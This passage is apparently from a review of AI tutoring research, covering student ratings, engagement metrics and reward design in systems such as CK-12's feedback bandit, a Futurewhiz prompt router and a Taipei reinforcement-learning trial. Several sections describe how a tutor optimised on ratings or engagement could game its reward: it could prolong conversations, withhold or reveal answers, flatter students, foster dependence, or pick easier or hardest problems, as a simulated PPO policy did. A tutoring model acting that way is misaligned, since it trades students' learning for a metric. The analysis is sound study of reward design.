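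In the second, larger trial, 64 students completed at least one exchange. Before each hint, one condition used an open prompt, which asked only what the bug might be, and the other used a directed prompt, which also asked how the bug affected the program and how one might fix it. Directed prompts led more students to propose a way forward (p = 0.002), and those students were significantly less satisfied with their hints (p = 0.017). The tests treat each reflection or rating as independent, although many came from the same students, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. Students in the two conditions were about equally likely to solve the problem on their next attempt. Choi and colleagues did not measure learning, so better reflection is a sign of effort that other research links to learning.

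### Why good teaching can get a poor rating

In interviews with 17 of the Harvard students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that this struggle was part of what made the teaching work, but that students took it as a sign they weren't learning. A student whose AI tutor answers a question with another question is in much the same position, still stuck and with more to do.

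Fluent explanations make people overestimate how much they have learned. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke smoothly or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Viewers of the smooth version expected to remember more but remembered the same amount. At Harvard, students who found the instructor effective reported a feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher. They mostly understood "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Once the analysis accounted for this, whether the class had been active or passive made no significant difference to the feeling of learning. Language models are very good at producing clear, well-organised text, so this bias could matter more for AI tutors than for lecturers.

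Beginners also lack the knowledge to check their own understanding. The Harvard students who scored higher on a test of basic mechanics before the course gave ratings that tracked their results more closely. This is a problem for developers because a tutor's main users don't yet know the subject.

A student may also mark a tutor down for withholding an answer, even when the student could have worked it out. The Berkeley data don't establish how common this is. The tutor gave away the answer in about 6% of messages in one semester and 0.4% in the other, and the ratings of those messages did not differ clearly from the rest. Students correctly applied 68% of the suggestions they acted on when the message contained the answer and 51% when it didn't, and the gap was wider in the second semester. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying. Correct edits went with better ratings,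 so revealing answers could still raise a tutor's ratings indirectly.

### Who rates, and when

In the first Berkeley semester, all 954 ratings came from 274 of the 681 students. In the second, 639 of 958 students rated at least one message. The tutor responded only to failed submissions, so students who failed more often had more messages to rate, and those who got everything right the first time had none. A reward model trained on these data would mostly learn the preferences of struggling students who choose to give ratings.

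Low participation is a problem only if the students who rate aren't typical, in which case it can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of students find a guiding question helpful and the rest find it annoying, but only 20% of the first group rate it, compared with 60% of the second. Out of 1,000 students, 140 would rate the question helpful and 180 unhelpful, so most ratings would be negative even though most students liked the question. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't fix this, but making it easier or more natural to rate might. In the second Michigan trial, where the system showed each hint with a choice of "Helpful" or "Unhelpful", students rated 93% of hints.

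Students usually give ratings before they have any independent evidence of what they learned. Universities typically collect them in the last weeks of a course, before final grades, and the Harvard students gave theirs just before the test. Students rating a tutor's reply may know whether it fixed the current problem, but they can't yet know whether they could solve the next one alone.

Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam so that students can see how much they are learning. At the start of another course, they also tried a 20-minute presentation on why effective learning can feel unproductive. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved. This suggests that attitudes can change, but it doesn't show that the students' ratings became more accurate.

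### What ratings do capture

Students can often tell when a response is confusing, irrelevant or plainly wrong. The Berkeley scale had separate options for nonsensical and misleading feedback, and a developer can look up the messages that received those ratings. At Michigan, some students in the first trial complained in writing that a hint was irrelevant or that they had received the same one twice. The researchers compared hints with students' written reflections, saw that some hints had missed the students' main concern, and added the reflections to the tutor's instructions for the second trial. With only a thumbs-down, they would have known that something was wrong but not what to fix.

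Ratings should also reveal rudeness, though the Berkeley data can't be used to test this because the judge found no offensive messages. Ratings are less reliable for detecting factual errors. A beginner will notice an explanation that contradicts itself or code that doesn't run, but may give the top rating to a fluent explanation of the wrong idea.

### Which tutor would training on ratings favour?

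None of these studies trained a tutor on the ratings it collected, so the effects of such training can only be inferred. It would most likely produce a tutor that explains clearly and completely, gets the student past the current obstacle quickly, and asks for little effort. The tutor would probably make fewer confusing or irrelevant remarks than one without this training, but it could also learn to ask fewer questions, skip requests for reflection, and give the answer sooner. Choi and colleagues make a similar argument about training on users' preferences in general, but they did not test it either. Praise and agreement may also raise ratings, though the best evidence on that comes from chatbots outside education.

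The Harvard result gives a rough idea of how strongly ratings could push a tutor toward telling. If feelings of learning follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.56 standard deviations means a random student from the lecture would report learning more than a random student from the active class about 65% of the time. In the invented algebra example, a slightly lower figure of 62% was enough to make the tutor tell almost every time when the drift penalty was weak. Real ratings of a tutor's replies would be noisier, and the preference for being told could be weaker.

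Medical students felt they learned more from active sessions, so a tutor trained on their ratings might keep asking questions, whereas one trained on first-year undergraduates' ratings would learn to stop. If a developer pooled ratings from both groups, the group that rated more often would have more influence on how the tutor teaches.

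## Does more engagement mean more learning?

Only some students rate a tutor, but all of them leave a record of messages, clicks, time spent and exercises finished, which developers can collect without asking students for anything. These data measure how active a student was, which is only loosely related to whether the student was thinking.

### Kinds of engagement

Education researchers use "engagement" for at least three things. Behavioural engagement means taking part, for example by attending class or doing homework. Emotional engagement is how students feel about the subject, the teacher and their classmates. Cognitive engagement is the mental work a student puts into the material. A platform's logs mostly capture behavioural engagement, and a survey question about enjoyment captures some of the emotional kind.

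*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) offers a way to judge cognitive engagement from what students visibly do. ICAP stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive. The framework predicts that students learn most in the interactive mode and least in the passive one. The examples below are invented and use the equation 3(x − 4) = 18.

| Mode | What the student does | With an AI tutor | What a message count shows |
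|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information | Reads a worked solution | 0 |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Clicks "next step" three times, then copies x = 10 | 4, if clicks count |
| Constructive | Produces something that goes beyond the material | Explains why dividing by 3 first saves work | 1 |
| Interactive | Builds on a partner's ideas, and the partner does the same | Proposes expanding the brackets, tests the tutor's objection, and revises the plan | 3 or more |

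"Active" has a narrower meaning here than in the Harvard physics experiment, where students in the active classes solved problems in groups. This scheme would often count that work as constructive or interactive. Choosing an answer from a menu or replying yes or no counts only as active. A conversation in which one partner explains and the other says "uh-huh" isn't interactive, however many turns it has.

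Chi and Wylie link each mode to a different mental process. Passive students tend to store new information separately from what they already believe. In one of their examples, a student who had read about blood clotting could correctly describe how platelets form a scab. But when asked for her own theory of how a cut heals, she said the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. Active students are more likely to connect new information with what they know. Constructive students infer things the material didn't state, and interactive students also draw on their partner's inferences.

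The ranking is a hypothesis. Chi and Wylie support it with laboratory and classroom studies of note-taking, concept maps and self-explanation. They accept that visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to thinking, since a student who reads in silence may be thinking hard. Problem solving is especially hard to classify, because a student may be putting numbers into a familiar formula or working out a new method. They therefore recommend reading what students produce. Counts of messages and minutes don't include what students wrote, and in the table above the student who clicks through the solution scores higher than the one who explains it.

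### More messages, more practice, larger gains

The best evidence in favour of message counts comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which paid 2,383 students to take part and tested them on questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each student took a 27-question quantitative or verbal test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos.

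Northcutt and colleagues then counted how many chat messages each student wrote in the AI sessions, leaving out answers to practice problems, and how many practice problems the student got right at the first attempt. The comparisons adjust for the student's starting score, the tutor and the version of the test.

| Difference between sessions | Quantitative (1,137 sessions) | Verbal (998 sessions) |
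|---|---|---|
| Replies 10 seconds slower | 5.2 fewer student messages | 1.3 fewer, not significant |
| 10 more student messages | 0.5 more problems right first time | 0.7 more, not significant |
| 10 more problems right first time | Learning gain 5.6 points larger | 2.3 points larger, not significant |

All three quantitative links are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.002), but the path from messages to learning through correct practice is weak. Multiplying the estimates for the last two links shows that ten more messages were associated with an extra gain of about 0.3 points by this path. At that rate, a student would need to write about 127 more messages to get one more test question right, which is worth 3.7 points. The average student wrote between 14 and 35 messages in the hour, depending on the tutor.

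The analysis was also exploratory. Northcutt and colleagues ran 276 tests with various definitions of reply time, engagement and practice, then chose which ones to feature. They corrected the p-values for the number of tests, so chance probably doesn't explain the quantitative results. Motivation is a more likely explanation, because a keen student may write more, practise more and learn more with any tutor. When the researchers split each session in half to check the order of events, messages in the first half no longer significantly predicted correct practice in the second (p = 0.09).

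Correct practice is also an imperfect measure, because a tutor that gave answers away would raise the count of correct answers. The AI tutor wrote the answer key, and students could consult the tutor before submitting an answer.

The verbal students sent fewer but longer messages, and the total number of words was similar. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that a message count may capture engagement differently in the two sections. If so, a reward based on message count would favour anything that breaks a conversation into short turns.

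Training changes the tutor, not the students, so comparisons between tutors matter more for training than comparisons between students. The rank correlation between a tutor's average number of student messages and its average learning gain was only 0.11 in the quantitative section and 0.20 in the verbal section. Students of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote the fewest messages, about 14 each, and gained 15.7 points. Students of Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote about 30 each and gained 12.1 points, the smallest gain of the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections. The differences in gains between these tutors were not statistically significant, so the data don't show that GPT-5.5 Pro taught better. But a developer who picked a tutor by message count would have had little reason to expect more learning from it.

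Students tended to send more messages to tutors that replied faster. Across the 12 tutors, typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds, and the rank correlation between reply time and student messages was −0.81. This is partly because quicker replies leave time for more exchanges in an hour, so a company could raise its engagement figures with faster hardware and no change to the teaching. Northcutt and colleagues think that speed may help learning indirectly, by leaving more time for practice. That is plausible for the quantitative section, but the study had no group that practised GRE problems alone, so it can't separate the value of the chat from that of the practice.

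### Nearly four times as long for a similar gain

*Ruffle&Riley* (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested a tutor meant to make learners do constructive work. The learner teaches a biology lesson to Ruffle, a student character, and can ask Riley, a professor character, for help. Both characters run on GPT-4. In the second of two online experiments, adults either taught Ruffle or just read the same 640-word text about the parts of a cell. The analysis covers 72 people who passed the attention checks and said they had not looked up answers.

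| | Ruffle&Riley | Reading only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 20.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Self-rated engagement (out of 7) | 5.50 | 5.05 |
| Improvement on a 6-point test | 1.94 | 2.16 |

The Ruffle&Riley users took much longer than the readers, but neither engagement ratings nor test results differed significantly. The readers learned about four times as much per minute. The study had so few participants that it can't rule out a real advantage for Ruffle&Riley of up to about half a point on the test. Nobody took a delayed test, which might have favoured the people who had to explain the lesson in their own words.

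The first experiment, with 58 people in the analysis, also included two simpler chatbots that asked review questions and showed model answers. People rated their enjoyment of Ruffle&Riley at 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4 for each simpler chatbot, and found it more helpful for understanding the lesson. But the Ruffle&Riley group's test scores did not differ significantly from those of any other group.

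Schmucker and colleagues also compared the conversations of the 31 people who finished the full Ruffle&Riley activity in the second experiment. How much people improved was correlated with the number of words they wrote (0.40), but not clearly with the number of messages they sent (0.11). This fits ICAP, because longer explanations are more likely to contain the learner's own ideas. The result is tentative because it comes from a table of 20 correlations in a small group. It's also a poor reason to reward word counts, because a tutor could raise them by asking students to write more about anything.

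### A tutor that students rarely used

A single session is too short to show what students do when a tutor is available every day. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily maths sessions for students below grade level. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

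The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, focuses on the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. But these gains are close to what earlier research found for Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The experiment also can't isolate Khanmigo's contribution, because the treated grades received the exercises and the tutor together.

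Records from the second year suggest that the contribution was small. Of 563 students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. Even after a mistake, the median student asked for help or otherwise wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of exercise sessions. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by content:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
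| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Counting messages gives all five types equal weight, although only about one message in seven clearly showed constructive thinking, as defined in the ICAP framework. The bare answers are harder to judge. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a number typed in reply to a question may be minimal effort or may be exactly the reply the tutor's question was meant to get.

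In the treated grades, students who mastered more skills each week scored higher at the end of term. Students who chatted more also scored slightly higher, but after accounting for skills mastered, neither chatting nor minutes of practice predicted scores. These are correlations, and the students who mastered the most skills may have differed in other ways. They still suggest that two students who both practised for 40 minutes could have learned very different amounts.

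Getting students to use an AI tutor more doesn't necessarily raise their achievement. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is what limits AI tutoring, which seems right, since a tutor can't help students who don't use it. But they also describe another experiment, on a literacy platform in American elementary schools, in which human tutors encouraged students to use the software more. Usage rose, but achievement did not. When Khan Academy tried to make Khanmigo more prominent in January 2026 by having the chat window open by default, the researchers detected no change even in how often students wrote.

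More learning can also come with less activity. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students on a practice platform, some of whom were randomly given AI help. Those students attempted fewer questions than the others, but answered more accurately and needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. A reward that counted attempted questions would have scored the AI help lower. The evidence that these students learned more is weaker. On a test a week later, the gains were only marginally significant and appeared mainly when students with AI help also had to show mastery before moving on.

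### When students game the tutor

Students can exploit a tutor's rules too. Researchers call this "gaming the system", as distinct from reward hacking, which the model does. Some students keep asking for hints until one gives the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the software accepts a number.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured how off-task behavior relates to learning. Observers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 use a Cognitive Tutor to learn about scatterplots over two class periods. They made a total of 563 observations, looking at each student in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, from the corner of their eye so that the student wouldn't notice.

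| Behaviour | Share of time | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | 3% | −0.38 |
| Chatting about something else | 11% | −0.19, not significant |
| Doing nothing | 3% | −0.08, not significant |
| Other solitary distractions, such as a magazine | 1% | −0.08, not significant |

Gaming was rarer than chatting but had a much clearer link with poor results, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge and general achievement. Lost time can't fully explain the link, because students lost as much time to doing nothing, which was less clearly linked with poor results. The eight students who gamed most often averaged 44% on the final test, while 24 students who started with equally low scores but were never seen gaming averaged 68%. With only eight heavy gamers, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and students may have gamed because they were already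 lost. Baker and colleagues therefore show that gaming is a warning sign, but not that it causes poor learning.

Gaming is a problem for developers because it produces a lot of data. Baker and colleagues note that it would count as on-task behaviour if "on task" meant looking at the screen. A count of clicks, hints opened or exercises completed would probably rank students who game the tutor above classmates who stopped to think.

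Conversational tutors have the same problem. Three Ruffle&Riley users asked Riley for help before every reply and had the lowest test scores of any group, though three people are too few to support a general conclusion. In the researchers' paraphrase, one student told Khanmigo to "just give me it" because the question was already marked wrong.

### What might an engagement reward teach a tutor?

None of these experiments trained a tutor on engagement, so they can't show directly what such training would do. But they reveal some ways a tutor could increase engagement without increasing learning.

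The simplest way for a tutor to raise a count of messages or minutes is to prolong the conversation. Ruffle&Riley shows that a conversation can take nearly four times as long as reading without a measurable benefit, although its designers were not trying to prolong it. A tutor trained on message counts could learn to split one explanation into six short turns or to delay a hint the student needs. Training on student ratings would probably have the opposite effect, leading the tutor to give a complete answer sooner. A tutor that withholds answers because this keeps students typing may look like a good Socratic teacher in a transcript, even when a student would learn more from being told the answer.

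A reward for return visits could favour cliffhangers, such as ending a session with "there's a trick that makes this much easier, shall I show you tomorrow?", though these studies did not observe this. An automatic check in *StudentBench* found interactive questions in practically every AI session, so the presence of a question is weak evidence that it was meant to bring the student back.

There is more evidence that tutors can keep students engaged by making tasks easier. Ruffle often accepted incomplete explanations, such as a mention of cellular respiration that left out its inputs and outputs. This moved the conversation along too quickly, and 31 of 34 users reached the end. Nobody trained Ruffle to be lenient, but a reward for completed sessions would favour leniency. The tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained to increase predicted correct answers learned to ask easier questions.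 Rewarding completion could have a similar effect, because students are less likely to abandon work they find easy.

The claim that praise and dependence raise engagement is an inference. Praise could keep students in a conversation because it is pleasant, but none of the comparisons above varied praise on its own. Ruffle was instructed to encourage students, but it also had much else that the simpler chatbots lacked. Dependence would increase both messages and return visits, since a student who can't start a problem alone has to come back. The students who asked for help before every reply are an example of what dependence could look like, but they aren't evidence that a tutor's training can cause it.

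A developer could avoid some of these problems by scoring the content of students' messages instead of counting them. Oreopoulos and Low used a language model to sort many of the Khanmigo messages, and a developer could use the same method to reward messages that contain reasoning, but not clicks, jokes or "idk". A tutor could still raise its score by asking students to explain every step, including steps they mastered long ago.

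## What happened when tutoring systems optimised logged student behaviour?

Few developers have trained a tutoring system on logged student behaviour and then tested it on real students. The largest such system belongs to the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit that offers free online science courses to middle and high school students. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learned what help to give after a wrong answer.

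### How CK-12's system chose its help

In a CK-12 practice session, a student who gets a question wrong sees one piece of help and tries again before moving on to another question. The session ends after ten correct responses. Experts wrote several pieces of help for most questions, including short hints, paragraphs from the lesson and definitions of key terms. The system can also remove a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, reveal the first letter of a written answer, or offer no help.

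For several months, the system chose among these options at random, so students who saw a hint did not differ systematically from those who saw a paragraph. The researchers could therefore attribute differences in results to the help itself. Using data from about one million students, they assessed 43,355 options, which they call assistance actions, across 10,210 questions. A bandit algorithm then picked the option with the best average reward for each question, so everyone who got that question wrong would see the same help.

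The designers wanted to promote knowledge and engagement but could observe neither. They worked with subject experts to list seven measures that the logs did contain, such as whether the student got the next question right and how confident the student felt at the end. They settled on a combination of two:

reward = 0.4 × success on the second attempt + 0.6 × estimated ability

Success is scored 1 or 0. The ability estimate is based on the student's first attempts at all the questions in the session. It comes from item response theory, a statistical method that infers a student's level from which questions they got right and how hard those questions were. The success term was meant to keep students engaged by getting them past the current question, and the ability term was meant to favour help that is also useful on other questions. Neither term depends on what students remember after the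 session.

### When the two goals conflict

One biology question about proteins in cell membranes shows how the two terms can disagree. Between 872 and 986 students saw each option.

| Help shown | Right on second attempt | Estimated ability | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.167 | 0.025 |
| Hint that "mono-" means single | 69.3% | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| Hint that "integral" means essential | 25.5% | −0.219 | −0.029 |
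| Paragraph on membrane proteins | 77.4% | 0.088 | 0.363 |
| Definitions of two key terms | 25.9% | −0.228 | −0.033 |

A reward based only on second attempts would favour the paragraph, while the combined reward favours the first hint. The paragraph's advantage on the second attempt is clear, but the hint's advantage of 0.107 in ability could easily be chance, because each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12. The table also shows why the designers wanted data, since two of the options did worse than no help even though experts wrote them all.

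Schmucker and colleagues looked for the same conflict in 178 biology questions where, according to a statistical test, the choice of help affected ability. They trained the algorithm on each goal in turn and estimated the results from records it had not trained on. They then repeated this for all 1,336 biology questions with enough data.

| What the algorithm optimised | 178 questions: right on second attempt | 178 questions: ability | All 1,336: right on second attempt | All 1,336: ability |
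|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 | 55.1% | 0.058 |
| Second attempts | 67.2% | 0.250 | 66.6% | 0.101 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 | 66.0% | 0.105 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 | 66.4% | 0.104 |

On the 178 questions, optimising success on the second attempt achieved only a little over half of the possible gain in ability. The combined reward achieved all of it and lowered second-attempt success less than optimising ability alone did. These results probably exaggerate the conflict between the two goals. With a 5% threshold, the test would flag about 67 of the 1,336 questions even if the choice of help never affected ability, and the researchers selected the 178 questions from the same records they used to compare the results.

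Over all 1,336 questions the conflict nearly vanished, partly because of how the algorithm works. For each question, it chooses the help that looks best for the second attempt unless the help that looks best for the longer-term goal is significantly better. Most questions had too little data to show a significant difference, so the algorithm often made the same choice whichever goal it was given.

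Some of these choices look like a mild form of gaming. The algorithm trained on the combined reward revealed the answer's first letter for about a third of the questions with written answers and removed a wrong option for 27% of the multiple-choice questions. Both hints make the second attempt easier without explaining anything, though they may still have helped some students remember the answer. For about half of the questions, the algorithm chose an explanatory paragraph. The study doesn't report whether ability rose less on the questions where the algorithm revealed the first letter.

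### The live test

Between April and July 2023, CK-12 randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions to either the trained algorithm or random help. In biology, students succeeded on 68.3% of second attempts with the algorithm, compared with 58.5% with random help, and completed 71.2% of sessions, compared with 67.6%. Their average ability was 1.013 with the algorithm and 0.866 with random help, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations judging by the reported margins of error. All three measures were also higher with the algorithm in the other five courses, although the difference in completed physics sessions, 48.6% compared with 47.5%, was within the margin of error.

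Random help is a weak comparison because it includes options that do worse than no help. Always showing the paragraph would be a fairer comparison, but Schmucker and colleagues tested that rule only on stored data. On that data, it led to 61.5% success on the second attempt and an ability of 0.089, compared with 67.3% and 0.112 for the trained algorithm. The live test also had no later exam, and most of the questions tested recall.

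Still, the ability estimate uses first attempts at other questions, so the gains extended beyond the questions students had just received help with. The system also had few ways to game its reward, because a bandit algorithm that can only choose from prepared help can't learn to flatter students or write out a full solution.

Personalising the help added almost nothing. The researchers tested whether some students would do better with an option other than the one that was best on average. Among more than 7,000 options, they found a significant benefit for second attempts in three cases and for ability in one.

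### Why designers choose quick signals

A designer who cares about ability might still have good reason to reward second attempts, because they need far fewer data. A standard formula gives the number of students who must see each option for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two options:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The gap is the difference in average results between the best and worst options for a question, and the variance measures how much individual students' results differ. Schmucker and colleagues report averages of both for the biology questions, which give these sample sizes:

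| Signal | Gap between best and worst | Variance | Students needed per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on second attempt | 0.230 | 0.221 | about 66 |
| Estimated ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | about 620 |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 750 |

Comparing second attempts on a question with six options would therefore require wrong answers from about 400 students, while comparing ability would require about 3,700. One piece of help directly affects the next attempt, but a student's ability estimate also depends on everything else in the session. Most questions will never get 3,700 wrong answers, since about 15% of the biology questions accounted for 80% of the errors.

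The figure for ability is probably too low. The average option had about 420 students. At that size, chance alone would create a gap of about 0.23 between the best and worst of six equally good options. Much of the 0.302 gap may therefore be noise, and detecting a smaller real gap would take more students. Finding the single best option is harder still, because it may be only slightly better than the second best.

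With too little data, optimising the better goal can produce worse results even on that goal. In early experiments, Schmucker and colleagues found that choosing help by estimated ability often meant choosing whichever option had done well by chance in the training data. For the average question, the best way to raise ability was to optimise success on the second attempt, because help that improved second attempts also tended to raise ability (a correlation of 0.27 within questions). This wouldn't work with every quick signal, since success on the second attempt had almost no correlation with success on the next question (0.04).

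Smaller platforms have an even stronger reason to use quick signals, but may not have enough data for those either. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier bandit experiment on maths help that rewarded success on the next question. It averaged about 6.5 students per option, and the algorithm did only slightly better than random choice.

### A router that improved only in simulation

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to choose how a conversational tutor teaches. They worked with Futurewhiz, a Dutch tutoring company, and prepared 20 sets of instructions for its language model. One set had the tutor ask Socratic questions, another had it coach the student step by step, and a third had the student explain the topic to the tutor. A router, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, used the subject and topic to choose one set for the whole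 conversation.

Many students never did an exercise after talking to the tutor, so there were few exercise results to use as a reward. Instead, an LLM judge read each conversation and marked each of 14 features as present or absent. The researchers weighted each feature by its correlation with experts' ratings of 138 sessions, then added up the weights of the features that were present.

Some of the resulting weights are odd for a measure of teaching. Students sending at least four substantive messages had a weight of 0.315, about twice the weight for showing understanding (0.150). Showing curiosity had a weight of −0.161, so the router received less reward when students asked questions that went beyond the basics. With only 138 sessions, a correlation has to be at least about 0.17 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the curiosity penalty may just be noise, but the router would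 still learn from it.

In a test with simulated students, the router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 and 0.640 for two fixed sets of instructions. In March and April 2026, Chang and colleagues tested it with 359 Dutch high-school students, who had 656 conversations, giving some students the router and the others the company's usual instructions. The router scored 0.565 and the usual instructions 0.569, a difference that chance could easily explain.

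Unlike the router in the simulated test, the live router had much less training in simulation and kept learning from real conversations each day. In simulation it had favoured having students explain the topic to the tutor in several subjects, including maths. Real conversations moved it towards coaching, whose instructions include opening every reply with praise or an acknowledgement. Coaching scored 0.622 in 45 conversations, compared with 0.568 for the usual instructions, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In the final week the router scored slightly higher than the usual instructions, though across only 86 conversations.

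Chang and colleagues also recorded how often students went on to do an exercise the same day. Students did so after 19.6% of conversations with the usual instructions and 19.1% of those where the router used the instructions it rated highest. In about a fifth of its conversations, the router picked instructions at random, with better-rated ones more likely to be picked. Students did an exercise after 28.1% of these conversations, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The students in this group who did exercises also had the lowest accuracy, at 64.3% compared with 71.4% for the usual instructions, though these differences could also be due to chance.

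Conversations that led to an exercise had slightly higher judge scores (0.599 compared with 0.560). Chang and colleagues take this as support for the score, but a simpler explanation is that a student who answers well both raises the score and is invited to practise, because the tutor is instructed to display a practice button once the student shows enough understanding.

Conversations of at least five turns were about three turns shorter with the router, but length did not differ significantly across all conversations. Chang and colleagues call the shorter conversations more efficient teaching, but students may instead have given up sooner. The effect on learning is unclear because too few students did exercises to show whether the router made a difference, and those who did had chosen to.

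### Matching problems to skill in Taipei

An experiment in Taipei did measure learning, with a paper exam that students took without digital devices. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course in ten high schools, where all students had the same lessons and AI tutor. Half of the students, chosen at random, practised with problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

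The algorithm estimated each student's skill from the number of serious attempts they needed to solve a problem. A language model did the counting and ignored resubmissions that only fixed a typo or the formatting. For each topic, the algorithm estimated how many attempts a student would need at the start and how many after mastering it. The reward depended on how much of the gap between those numbers remained:

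| Share of the gap remaining | Matching difficulty |
|---|---|
| More than 60% | Easy |
| 40% to 60% | Medium |
| 20% to 40% | Hard |
| 20% or less | Very hard |

The reward was 1 for a problem of matching difficulty and fell by 0.25 for each level of difference. For example, a student might need five attempts at the start and two after mastering the topic. When the estimate reaches three attempts, a third of the gap remains, so a hard problem gets the full reward and an easy one, two levels away, gets 0.5. The reward did not include time spent, messages or finished sessions.

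Students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, enough to move a median student to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with more Python experience gained almost nothing. The main analysis covers 770 students and leaves out 154 seniors, who took a faster course in which the algorithm was active for only about half the time. With the seniors included, the effect falls to about 0.115 and is no longer statistically significant.

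The algorithm also led students to spend more time on the platform and make more attempts, although they solved about the same number of problems. Once Chung and colleagues accounted for either time or attempts, almost none of the algorithm's effect on exam scores remained. They conclude that it worked by increasing engagement. However, they didn't randomise engagement, and they calculate that an unmeasured factor with a moderate influence on both engagement and scores could explain the link between the two.

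Another possible explanation is that the algorithm assigned harder problems on average, which take more time and more attempts. Chung and colleagues argue against this using a pilot study that assigned difficulty at random, in which students given harder problems did not score significantly better. But that analysis had only 28 students, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.

If engagement did cause the gains, it came from giving students suitable problems, since the algorithm wasn't trained to increase engagement. An algorithm rewarded directly for minutes or attempts could increase both by assigning problems that were badly worded or far too hard for the student.

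Even the Taipei reward could be gamed in simulation. When the researchers gave the same reward to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, probably because their simulated students always learn more from a harder problem. After a few very hard problems, a simulated student reaches the level where such problems are the right match. By the paper's formulas, this strategy would earn an average reward of about 0.93 over 15 problems with a student of middling learning speed, compared with a simulated average of 0.94 for the trial's algorithm.

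A real beginner given only very hard problems might give up. Chung and colleagues stopped PPO from assigning only very hard problems by adding a penalty for starting with problems that were too difficult. In the trial, a different algorithm planned the sequence, and both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module.

### Rewarding engagement directly

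Two other projects made engagement part of the reward, and neither measured learning. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to guide Chinese primary-school children through science questions without giving away the answer. They based the engagement score on surface cues in the tutor's reply, including rhetorical questions, analogies, extreme-value language and openings that invite a guess. In a real platform's logs, these cues tended to go with follow-up questions from children. An LLM judge supplied the other main part of the reward, which had equal weight and was higher when the reply demanded more complex thinking than the child's question did.

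The engagement score depends only on the tutor's wording, so a reply can score well even if a child wouldn't answer it. An invented reply such as "What's the hottest thing in the whole universe? Could a leaf be like a tiny oven?" contains several of the cues and could score well, but it would do little to explain why plants need sunlight. The correlation in the logs may also reflect the topics, since a question about black holes is likely to attract both dramatic language and curious children.

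Wang and colleagues tested the model on 30 questions with a simulated child. A conversation counted as a success if the child stated the key idea within four rounds and the tutor used none of the key terms. The model succeeded on 19 questions after reinforcement learning and on 15 after only imitating example dialogues, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers never removed the engagement score on its own, so its contribution is unknown. They also didn't test whether real children asked more questions, which the score was supposed to predict.

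In *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bora based the reward on students' actual replies. The paper is a one-student Stanford course project, so it deserves less weight than the trials above, but Bora is unusually open about a result that turned out to be wrong. Bora trained a model on records of 503 tutoring episodes with human tutors from a language-learning product. The model learned to choose the tutor's next move from eight types, such as asking a follow-up question, giving an example or correcting an error.

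The reward was −1 if the student didn't respond and +1 if they did. It rose by 0.5 when the reply reached 5 words, and again at 15 and 30, and fell by 0.25 if the reply had only one or two words. The reward didn't depend on whether the student's language was correct, so a rambling 30-word reply earned 2.5 and a correct one-word answer earned 0.75.

Such a reward could discourage a tutor from correcting mistakes. In the records, students wrote an average of 7.9 words after a correction and 17.6 after a follow-up question. The records contain only 22 labelled corrections, and the labels came from simple keyword rules, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

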